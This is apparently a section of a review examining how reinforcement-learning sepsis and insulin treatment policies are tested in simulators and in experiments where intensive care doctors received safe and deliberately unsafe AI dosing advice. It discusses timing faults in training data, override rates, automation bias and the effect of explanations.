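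For the same reason, passing the rules is weak evidence that a policy is good. For the heart-surgery patient, who had signs of fluid in her lungs, the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and 0.13 µg of vasopressor. The fluid rate, 212 mL per hour, is below the limit in scenario D, and the vasopressor dose is far below the limit in scenario B. The change from no vasopressor to 0.13 µg is also too small to count as a sudden jump. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients who have fluid in their lungs among the hazards that still need a rule, but until someone writes that rule, only a person reading the case would notice the problem.

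A program could follow all four rules while ignoring each patient's condition. For example, if it gave everyone 60 mL of fluid per hour and 0.05 µg of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, it would never break a rule or change a dose suddenly, so it would score better than the doctors and both versions of the AI Clinician. It would also put every patient on a vasopressor, although most of them don't need one.

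## Experiments on simulated patients

A policy that gave everyone the same modest doses could stay within every written safety limit, but it would do badly on simulated patients. A simulator is a program that calculates how a patient responds to each treatment. Researchers can run a policy in it from admission to discharge, count the deaths and dangerous readings, and then treat the same virtual patients again with a different policy. Researchers can't do this with past records, because each real patient received only one course of treatment.

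In a simulator, researchers also know the true effect of every action because it is part of the program, so they can test the methods for learning and evaluating policies as well as the policies themselves. They generate artificial records, use them as they would hospital records to learn a policy and estimate its value, and then run the policy in the simulator to check the estimate. These experiments have exposed serious faults in how researchers handle time.

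### Equations and learned models

Some simulators consist of physiological equations. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of a ventilator policy on digital twins, computer models that stand in for patients. Each component of a twin represents part of the lungs or of gas transport in the blood, and follows equations that conserve mass. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* includes a simpler simulator of low blood pressure. It tracks the effective volume of blood in the circulation and the concentration of vasopressor where the drug acts, neither of which appears in the records. Fluid and vasopressor therefore act differently, and a dose takes time to affect blood pressure.

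Other simulators learn from records how patients respond to treatment. The AI Clinician's transition table is a basic example. A newer one, *EHR-MPC* (2026), trains a model to generate the likely course of a sepsis patient, then searches for the treatment whose predicted course best meets a chosen goal. Doctors can change the goal without retraining the model. Learned simulators can cover processes for which nobody has written equations, but they infer treatment effects from doctors' past choices, so they inherit the confounding in the records.

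The usual checks can miss bias that a simulator has learned from patient records. *Organ-Agents* (2025) describes a simulator built on language models. Its developers took real sepsis patients who had received fluid within an hour of diagnosis and simulated a delay of three to six hours. They also simulated early fluid for patients who had received it late. They compared the simulated courses with those of similar real patients who had received fluid at the simulated time, and concluded that the simulator is strong at predicting what would happen under different treatment. But doctors may have had reasons for waiting that the database doesn't contain. Those reasons could bias the simulator and the comparison group in the same way, so the two would agree even if the simulator were wrong about the effect of delay.

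A third option is to simulate patients using a small set of invented rules. The sepsis simulator in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) has four vital signs and three treatments that are either on or off. A patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal, and goes home when all four are normal and no treatment is active. Some patients also have diabetes, which affects both treatment and outcome, but the policy's inputs don't include it. The model is too simple to guide real treatment, but researchers know exactly what the confounder is and can measure how much it distorts a method's results.

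### Treatments paired with later measurements

Most sepsis policies, like the AI Clinician, learn from records divided into 4-hour windows. The summary of the patient's state is complete only when the window ends, but the doctor chose the treatment before then. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (2026) examined the consequences of this mismatch in *Off by a beat*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

| Time | Event |
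|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | MAP stays near 75, no vasopressor |
| 12:20 | MAP drops to 50 |
| 12:30 | Doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.2 µg per kg per minute |
| 12:45 | MAP 68 |
| 14:00 | MAP 74 |
| 15:30 | MAP 76 |

The four readings after noon average 67, above the usual target of 65, but three of them come after the drug. If researchers pair this average with the treatment from the same window, the patient appears to have had an adequate MAP when the doctor started norepinephrine. In fact, the MAP was adequate because of the norepinephrine, and the average hides the reading of 50 that prompted the treatment. A program that learns from many such pairs may recommend the drug to patients who have a MAP of 67 without treatment.

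The policy can't use future measurements at the bedside, so at 16:00 it would receive a summary of the previous four hours and recommend treatment for the next four. But in training, it learned which treatment goes with a summary of the same four hours in which it was given.

Jeter and colleagues warned of such misleading pairs in 2019. Tang and colleagues later studied how common the faulty pairing is and how much harm it could do. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers they examined on RL for sepsis, including their own earlier work, used it. The resulting policies recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, though the share of actual decisions affected could be higher or lower.

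The team also ran simulations based on clinical data. In these, a learned policy with the timing fault did not change mortality, while one without it reduced mortality by 8–10%. It is unclear from Emory's account whether this reduction is relative or absolute. If 22 of every 100 patients would otherwise die, a relative reduction would leave about 20 deaths and an absolute one 12 to 14. An absolute reduction would be hard to believe, since large trials of fluid volumes and pressure targets found no significant difference in deaths. The contrast between the two policies is more convincing than the size of the benefit, because an error in the simulation would affect both.

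The correction is to shift the treatments back by one step, which pairs each state with the treatment from the following window. For the patient above, the morning MAP of 75 is then paired with the norepinephrine that the doctor started at 12:30. Each state then contains only information that was available when the doctor made the decision.

Researchers can't detect this fault using test data that share it. If they keep a fifth of the patients out of training but prepare their records with the same code, those records will also include patients with a MAP of 67 and a new vasopressor, many of whom did well because the drug had already worked. A policy that recommends the drug at 67 matches their treatment and is credited with their survival. Testing on data from a second hospital won't reveal the error either if those data are prepared in the same way. In a simulator, the drug acts only after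 the policy has chosen it, so the policy gets no such credit.

### A simulated trial of time windows

Shifting the treatments creates a different problem. The table shows how the example patient would appear in three versions of the data.

| Preparation of the data | MAP before treatment | Treatment | MAP afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and treatment from the same window | 67 | Norepinephrine | Average for 16:00–20:00 |
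| Treatment shifted back by one step | 75 | Norepinephrine | 67 |
| Original times | 50 | Norepinephrine | 68 |

In the shifted data, the norepinephrine seems to have lowered the patient's blood pressure to 50, even though that drop was the reason for the treatment.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often this reversal happens with insulin. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, it found 39,342 cases where doctors raised the dose in reaction to a high glucose reading, typically after 14 minutes, and 2,049 where they reduced or stopped it in reaction to a low one, typically after 8 minutes. Shifting the treatment reversed the order of the reading and the reaction when both fell in the same window, which happened in more than 70% of cases even with 1-hour windows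 and more often with longer ones. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a reading comes at a random moment and the doctor reacts 14 minutes later, both fall in the same 1-hour window 77% of the time and in the same 4-hour window 94% of the time.

Averaging also concealed many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, and merged separate dose changes into one.

The researchers then tested whether this matters by simulating patients with the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. The virtual patients were 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. The researchers used 18 of them for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. The task was to set the insulin infusion rate for up to 48 hours, with a random interval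 of 10 minutes to 2 hours between decisions.

A program that had learned by trial and error in the simulator acted as the doctor. Frost and colleagues used a version that was only 70–80% as good as the best one, so that other policies had room to improve on it. They made four training sets from its records. One kept the original decision times, another treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, and the other two averaged the data over 2-hour or 4-hour windows, with the treatments correctly shifted. They trained three offline algorithms on each set. One imitates the simulated doctor, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on its decisions while staying close to the records. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination.

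| Training data | Result when the policy treated virtual patients | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Both Q-learning policies clearly better than the simulated doctor | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every 10 minutes | Only implicit Q-learning better, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| 2-hour windows | No policy better | Much too high |
| 4-hour windows | All three policies worse | Much too high |

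The policies from 4-hour windows scored up to 60% lower than those from the original times. The two safety measures were the share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L and the share of courses that ended early because glucose went below 0.6 or above 33.3. Only training on the original times consistently improved both. Imitation did worst on the windowed data, where nearly every course ended early. A policy can't properly copy even a competent doctor's decisions from data that misrepresent when the doctor made them.

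The last column of the table is the most worrying for a reviewer. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation, the method behind many of the estimates for sepsis and ventilator policies. On windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Nobody could have discovered this overestimate from hospital records alone, and the estimates would have looked like a good reason to start a trial in patients.

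The policies from windowed data failed although they had the correction that Tang and colleagues recommend. This doesn't contradict the simulations in which the correction helped, because the diseases and simulators were different. It does suggest that correct alignment isn't always enough. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using a semi-Markov method, which allows for unequal gaps between decisions. An ordinary method values an action at $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The semi-Markov version is

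$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ includes all the discounted rewards on the way. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 for every 10 minutes, the program multiplies the value of a state one hour away by 0.99⁶, or 0.94. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* shows how to adapt almost any value-based offline method in this way. Few researchers do so. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data to fixed intervals and only one modelled irregular decision times.

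The size of the effect may differ in sepsis. The virtual patients had only four inputs, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information than it would from a full hospital record. The simulated doctor also acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The experiment did not include methods like the AI Clinician's, which learn a model of patients and then calculate a policy from it.

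### Shorter steps

When Jeter and colleagues criticised the 4-hour step, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that it is "quite coarse". They defended it as a first compromise between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes, and wrote that later versions might use a shorter step. The data are a fair reason for a long step, since many laboratory tests happen only a few times a day. But the frequency of tests doesn't determine whether researchers pair a treatment with measurements from before or after it. A shorter step limits how long after the treatment those measurements can be taken, but it doesn't correct the order.

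Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive care stays, with the treatments correctly aligned. They trained policies at each step length and also evaluated each policy on test data divided at the other lengths, so that all the policies could be compared on the same test. The 1-hour and 2-hour policies were the best and most stable overall with one of two training methods, but the other method showed no consistent pattern.

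The advantage over doctors was small. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so a policy's value is the estimated percentage of patients who would survive under it. On 4-hour test data, the policies from the more stable training method had values between 94.4 and 94.9, compared with 94.1 for doctors, and all their uncertainty intervals included 94.1. This study had no simulator, so nobody knows which policy would have done best.

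It also showed that past records provide less evidence about a policy with shorter steps. A stay has eight times as many hourly steps as 8-hour steps, which gives a policy more chances to differ from what the doctors did. For the same training method and roughly 2,750 test patients, the effective sample size was between 306 and 341 when the test data had 8-hour steps, but between 26 and 50 with hourly steps. A policy with short steps is closer to how doctors work, but that doesn't guarantee sensible advice. Jeter and colleagues' policy used hourly data and still left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours.

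### Adding a model of the circulation

Another way to improve a policy is to supply some of the physiology that the records leave out. Blood pressure is a good example of why this might help. To a close approximation,

$$\mathrm{MAP} \approx \mathrm{CO} \times R, \qquad \mathrm{CO} = \mathrm{SV} \times F$$

where CO is the cardiac output (the blood the heart pumps per minute), $R$ is the resistance of the vessels, SV is the volume of one heartbeat and $F$ is the heart rate. A MAP of 60 can come from an output of 3 litres per minute and a resistance of 20 units, or from 6 litres and 10 units. The first patient may need fluid to fill the heart. The second has widened vessels, which a vasopressor would narrow. Their blood pressure is the same, and few records contain a direct measurement of output or resistance.

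*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) built equations like these into a sepsis policy. A neural network estimates the hidden quantities from the patient's history, and the equations convert the estimates back into heart rate and blood pressure. Training adjusts the network until the results match the real readings. The method worked well even when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the input data, and broke down only when they corrupted half. The estimated quantities become part of the patient's state, along with laboratory values and other measurements, and the policy chooses one of nine treatments every hour.

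The system predicts a range of outcomes for each treatment instead of a single average. It also estimates its own uncertainty by training several networks on different random samples of patients and measuring how much the networks' predictions differ. The researchers propose scoring each treatment by combining its predicted outcomes, this uncertainty and an estimate of what doctors would do.

Many of the recommendations make physiological sense. The policy gave vasopressors more often as blood pressure fell. The networks' outputs differed more when a patient began to deteriorate, and the records contain fewer such cases. For stable patients, the treatments had nearly equal values because the policy could correct a poor choice an hour later.

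However, the policy also recommended vasopressors more and more often as patients approached death. Doctors gave them in only about 40% of those states, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that some families and doctors had probably decided together to stop intensive treatment, and that the data did not include these decisions. The policy's advice might have helped some of the other patients, but past records can't show which ones.

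The uncertainty estimate didn't resolve this. The researchers tried versions that recommended a vasopressor only when a set share of the networks agreed, and the pattern stayed much the same. Networks that learn from the same hospital's records can all make the same mistake if those records lack a relevant fact, so their agreement doesn't show that the advice is right. Disagreement is still a good reason to withhold advice. The equations improve the description of the patient's circulation, but they don't remove confounding, because the program still learns from past cases which treatment leads to survival.

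### Time stamps for every input

A reviewer can find timing faults without knowing RL by asking for the time of every input relative to the decision. The developers should take a sample of real decisions and list each measurement the program used, when it was taken, when it became available to doctors, and when the treatment started. These times can differ by hours, because a laboratory may take an hour or more to report on a blood sample and a nurse may record a dose well after giving it. In the example above, the program may use the reading of 50 at 12:20 for the decision at 12:30, but not the reading of 68 at 12:45.

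The developers can also delete everything recorded after the decision and rerun the program on what remains. If the recommendation changes, the original depended on later information. They should use the code that prepared the training data for this test, because the code for live use may be correct even if the policy learned from faulty data.

Even when the data are in the correct order, averaging can remove the reason for a treatment. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the lowest and highest readings in each window, and how many separate dose changes the window combines. How long the advice will stay in force also matters. In the diabetes trial, policies that had learned to adjust insulin every 10 minutes could do harm when a dose ran for up to two hours. A developer who trained a policy on 4-hour steps but plans to update the screen every 15 minutes needs to explain why it should still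 work.

### What simulated patients leave out

A policy that is safe in a simulator is safe for patients only as far as the simulator predicts their responses correctly. If a policy treats 10,000 virtual patients without giving a harmful dose, its true rate of harm in that simulator is probably below 0.03%. The rate in a hospital could be far higher, and simulating more patients would not reveal it. A model of the heart and blood vessels leaves out tumours, recent operations and families' preferences for comfort care, all of which mattered in cases that doctors reviewed.

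RL makes this problem worse, because a program that searches for the highest reward will also find the simulator's mistakes. The rebuilt AI Clinician found one when it favoured a vasopressor followed by early discharge. Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in can't expose such a mistake, so the test should use a different simulator, preferably with equations that don't come from the same records. The equations for the ventilator digital twins include random noise to represent differences between the model and reality. This noise tests whether a policy still works when patients vary, but it can't replace an effect that the equations omit.

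A failure in a simulator is usually more informative than a success. If a policy harms virtual patients whose responses follow well-established physiology, its developers need to explain why real patients would do better. The failure may also come from an error in the simulator, but the developers can investigate that without putting anyone at risk. The same caution applies to the diabetes simulator, which is accepted as a substitute for animal studies but not for human trials. That acceptance covers glucose control, not septic shock.

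Virtual patients also receive exactly the dose that the policy chooses. In a hospital, a doctor reads the recommendation first and may follow it, change it or ignore it, so the harm from a bad policy depends partly on how often doctors recognise bad advice.

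## Experiments with clinicians shown safe and unsafe advice

Developers usually intend a learned treatment policy to advise a doctor, who makes the final decision. This arrangement protects patients only if doctors catch bad recommendations. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it conflicts with the evidence or one's own judgement. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

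A doctor's choice of fluid or vasopressor dose usually can't be checked against a right answer, as a mammogram reader's rating can. Researchers studying sepsis have therefore used doses so extreme that nearly any doctor would object, measured how much advice changes a prescription without judging whether the change was good, or asked a panel of experts to rate every possible choice.

### A simulated ward round

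The most realistic of these experiments used extreme doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues brought 38 intensive care doctors into a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The research team included several developers of the AI Clinician. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher playing the nurse.

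1. The doctor assessed the patient, chose a dose of fluid and of vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a second opinion from a senior doctor.
2. A large screen displayed the recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation.
3. The doctor chose the doses again and could again ask for a second opinion.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

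The last question separates ordinary disagreement from a concern about safety, since a doctor may prefer another dose without thinking the recommended one dangerous.

The researchers invented all the recommendations. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe. There were 228 trials in total, 76 of them with unsafe recommendations. The unsafe recommendations were extreme over- or underdoses, based on the safety rules that Festor and colleagues published in 2022. One was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

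| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (mL per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

So doctors could clearly tell the two kinds of advice apart, but they would have let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead.

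The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, compared with 29% for safe advice. The 92% includes doctors who would not have stopped the recommendation themselves but asked for a second opinion. Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%), asked for help with another 7, and did neither in 6. Counting the 7 as rejections assumes that the senior doctor would have been available and would have said no. Some of these doctors may also have wanted help for other reasons, since doctors asked for it in 40% of trials before seeing any advice. The 29% for safe advice leaves out requests for help, so the fair comparison is with 83%.

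Second opinions mattered most for junior doctors, defined as those with less than five years in intensive care. They asked for one in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations on their own, compared with 83% for senior doctors. Including requests for a second opinion raised the junior doctors' figure to 94%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only if a senior doctor is available to consult.

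The experiment also tested pressure from a colleague. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor not to stop it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the recommendation after first saying they would stop it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward. The nurse also had no authority over the doctors, and a consultant who trusted the system might well persuade more of them.

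### Doses that move without acceptance

Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of trials (105 of 228) after seeing the advice. A change isn't necessarily bad, but the vasopressor results in the table are worrying. Doctors changed the vasopressor dose eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice, even though they would have stopped most of the unsafe recommendations.

Part of the reason is that extreme advice is further from the doctor's own choice, so even a small step towards it is a large change. The researchers allowed for this with a measure of influence:

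$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

Influence is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. In an invented example, a doctor plans 0.1 µg of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.6, and settles on 0.2. The influence is only 0.2, and the doctor would probably say they had rejected the advice, but the patient gets twice the planned dose. A count of stopped recommendations would not capture this kind of harm. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

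The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of these doses. But that colleague would be reviewing a prescription the bad advice had already altered, so it would be better to also show them the dose the doctor had planned before seeing the advice.

### Disagreement before any advice

The doctors chose very different doses before the screen displayed anything, even though they had the same information about each patient. Among the 19 doctors whose eye movements the researchers recorded, first choices differed from the group's average by an average of 217 mL per hour for fluid and 0.04 µg per kilogram per minute for vasopressor. The fluid difference is almost as large as the 240 mL per hour that the 2022 safety rules forbid for a patient who already has far too much fluid. The spread also depended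 on the case. For example, doctors were more cautious with both treatments for the patient with infected heart valves.

This helps explain the 29%, because a recommendation close to the average would still be far from what many of the doctors wanted, and some of them would think it harmful. The 29% is the rate at which these doctors objected strongly to doses that most of their colleagues found acceptable. It is not simply a rate of false alarms, since stopping such a recommendation may have been reasonable.

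The doctors who missed the most unsafe advice started further from the average in their prescribing, but the correlation was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a hospital can't use prescribing habits to identify the doctors who need more protection.

### What an override rate can show

A hospital that installs such a system will probably count how often doctors override it, but the simulation results show why that count is a poor measure of safety. When tested on past records, about 2% of the AI Clinician's recommendations broke the written safety rules. Doctors in the simulation suite stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. These figures come from different settings, so combining them gives an illustration and not a forecast.

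Of 1,000 recommendations, 20 would then be unsafe, and doctors would stop about 17 of them. They would also stop 284 of the 980 safe ones. That makes 301 stops, of which about 1 in 18 concerns an unsafe recommendation. If $u$ is the share of advice that is unsafe, the override rate is

$$0.83\,u + 0.29\,(1-u) = 0.29 + 0.54\,u$$

| Share of advice that is unsafe | Override rate | Stops that concern unsafe advice | Unsafe recommendations that go through, per 1,000 |
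|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | None | 0 |
| 2% | 30% | 1 in 18 | 3 |
| 10% | 34% | 1 in 4 | 17 |
| 33% (as in the experiment) | 47% | 3 in 5 | 57 |

The override rate mostly reflects how often doctors disagree with ordinary advice. If a faulty update raised the share of unsafe advice from 2% to 10%, the override rate would rise by only 4 percentage points. A new group of doctors with different habits could easily cause a change of that size.

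A falling override rate is even harder to interpret, because the advice may have improved or doctors may have stopped checking it. Suppose doctors grow tired of the system and override 15% of recommendations roughly at random. The override rate has halved, which looks like growing trust, but doctors now follow 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations instead of 3.

That could happen through alarm fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore alarms because so many need no action. At 14 decisions per patient, as in the sepsis data, a doctor would reject safe advice about four times per patient and see an unsafe recommendation once in every three or four patients. If the software required a written reason for every override, doctors would write 301 reasons, 284 of them about safe advice. Many would soon type anything to close the window, or accept the advice and correct the dose later. None of the experiments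 in this section measured alarm fatigue, but interrupting doctors this often would create the conditions for it.

A record of the dose the doctor planned, the system recommended and the patient received in each case is more useful than the rate. Reviewers should look at accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones, because unsafe advice that doctors missed will be among those they accepted. In the example with 2% unsafe advice, a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would include any unsafe advice less than half the time. Reviewers would find more of it by searching for large doses, sudden changes and the other warning signs that clinicians look for in case review.

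### Advice from the real AI Clinician

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how doctors respond to recommendations from a real policy, the AI Clinician, rather than to invented advice with obvious errors. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 real patients drawn from a set of 24.

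The doctors saw some patients with no added information. For others, the screen showed the doses other doctors had given patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses. The table gives the average difference from the doses doctors chose without added information.

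| Added information | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the differences for the AI recommendations were statistically significant. The figures somewhat overstate the influence of the advice because they include differences in either direction, and two groups of doctors would differ a little even if neither saw any advice.

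The advice made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than what they would otherwise have given, and more varied when it was higher. A policy that recommends more vasopressor than usual, as the AI Clinician does, could therefore increase the needless variation between doctors that developers often hope to reduce.

The researchers found no useful way to predict who would follow the advice. Neither enthusiasm for AI nor years of experience made much difference. The experiment shows that the AI Clinician's advice changes prescriptions, but it can't show whether the changes would help patients, because nobody had judged whether each recommendation was right.

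### Taking half of a recommendation

Interviews help explain why doctors change their doses after seeing advice but don't match it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data from the same Boston hospital. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, with the AI's advice for three of them. The team chose moments when the policy recommended something quite different from what most doctors had done.

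Seven clinicians ignored the advice every time. Three either followed or rejected it completely, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of it for every patient. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating: they accepted the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the amount, or delayed one treatment to see whether the other worked. Overall, clinicians chose the same treatment as the policy about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not.

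The advice seems to have led some clinicians to depart from usual practice without adopting the policy's choice. The share of decisions that matched what most of the senior doctors chose was 63% without advice and 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions with advice that differed from the seniors' choice, only 6 fully matched the recommendation. With so few decisions, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests a problem that can't be found with estimates from past records.

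Those estimates assume that the patient receives the recommended combination. Suppose the policy recommends less fluid than usual, with a low dose of vasopressor to maintain blood pressure. A doctor who agrees with giving less fluid but doesn't want to start a vasopressor may give only the smaller amount of fluid. The patient then receives less support than either the policy or the doctor would have chosen alone, and no one has evaluated that treatment. Developers can reduce the risk by stating on the screen when two doses depend on each other, and by testing whether each half of the recommendation is safe without the other.

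The comments also revealed faults in the policy's design. One recommendation was 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Doctors were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they would normally recheck the patient after one or two. Eleven of the 24 wanted information that the policy didn't have, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether the heart would respond to more fluid. One said they would settle a disagreement with the system by doing these tests at the bedside. This is a sensible response to doubtful advice, but none of the experiments fully allowed it.

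### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help doctors reject bad advice by showing them when the system chose a dose for a poor reason. This works only if doctors look at the explanations and bad recommendations come with explanations that look bad.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed gaze recordings from 19 of the 38 doctors in the simulation study, made with glasses whose cameras followed their pupils. The other 19 had no usable recordings, mostly because the equipment could not track their eyes reliably. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, as a sign of attention.

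The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, how it was expected to change short-term mortality, the five most important patient variables, and the three past cases that most influenced the system. Doctors fixated on the whole screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Explanations received an average of 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

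The count was a quarter higher with unsafe advice, and the researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a real difference, so the result does not show that doctors ignore explanations when they are suspicious. The experiment also could not show whether a good explanation helps doctors spot bad advice, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advised dose was safe or unsafe.

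The doctors also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often after unsafe advice. They probably didn't need to with errors this extreme, since a huge dose of vasopressor is obviously wrong for someone with high blood pressure. To catch a subtler error, a doctor would have to check the chart again for the fact that makes the dose dangerous. The experiment provides no evidence that an odd recommendation prompts doctors to do that.

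The computer experiment with 86 doctors had a clearer result, because some doctors saw the recommendation without an explanation. Adding the explanation made almost no difference to their doses. But the explanation was weak, because it only listed the five variables on which the patient was most typical of the assigned state. This explained why the AI Clinician had assigned that state, but not why patients in that state should receive a particular dose. Several doctors said the variables made no physiological sense.

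In the interviews, explanations made clinicians feel better about the system but did not change how often they agreed with it. Adding a chart of the variables behind the patient's state raised the system's usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the recommendation alone. Everyone saw the recommendation alone first, so some of the rise may have come from getting used to the system. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised experiment from another field in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

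Doctors' opinions of explanations poorly predict how the explanations affect their behavior. In the simulation suite, ratings of the four explanations were unrelated to how much doctors looked at them. In the computer experiment, doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. A developer who reports that clinicians liked the explanations has therefore not shown that the explanations prevent errors. The direct test is to give one group of doctors bad advice with its real explanation and another group the same advice without the explanation, then compare how many in each group reject the advice.

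### Uncertainty and lists of options

A system could also show doctors how certain its recommendations are. In the computer experiment, the AI Clinician recommended a single pair of doses with no range, and Nagendran and colleagues think that doctors might follow advice more closely if it came with an estimate of certainty. That would help only if the estimated certainty were lower for wrong recommendations. In the simulation suite, one of the four explanations compared the recommended dose's score with those of the alternatives, a rough guide to the strength of the recommendation. But doctors saw all four explanations together, so its separate effect is unknown. None of the experiments here tested a display of uncertainty on its own.

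Another idea is to present several options when the policy has no strong preference. Tang and colleagues proposed this for RL in 2020. In a simple version, the policy lists every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best:

$$A(s) = \{\,a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \delta\,\}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the largest difference in value the developers consider unimportant. If three treatments have values of 62, 61 and 60 and all others are below 50, the list for $\delta = 3$ contains those three.

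Listing several treatments suits these policies well. When Sivaraman and colleagues displayed the AI Clinician's values for all 25 actions, they found that it often rated several about equally, so showing only the top one suggests more confidence than the values justify. A list also leaves the final choice to the doctor, who knows things that aren't in the database. But treatments with similar estimated values may have very different effects on a real patient, especially if some of the estimates come from a handful of records.

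The largest experiment on this question compared a single recommendation with two kinds of list. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases. Their model found the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, grouped them by treatment, and ranked the treatments by how many patients had died. It did not use RL. Before the experiment, five experts rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the model's advice. A decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a treatment with the top rating.

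| What the doctor saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommended treatment or a list of options to consider did much better than if they had always followed that advice, which was poor. Doctors who saw options to avoid did about as well as if they had always heeded the warnings. The researchers had expected lists to protect doctors from bad advice by making them think, but doctors did no better with a list of options than with no advice. Doctors who saw a single recommendation did best, but their advantage was statistically significant only over doctors who saw options to avoid, not over those who saw no advice or a list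 of options to consider.

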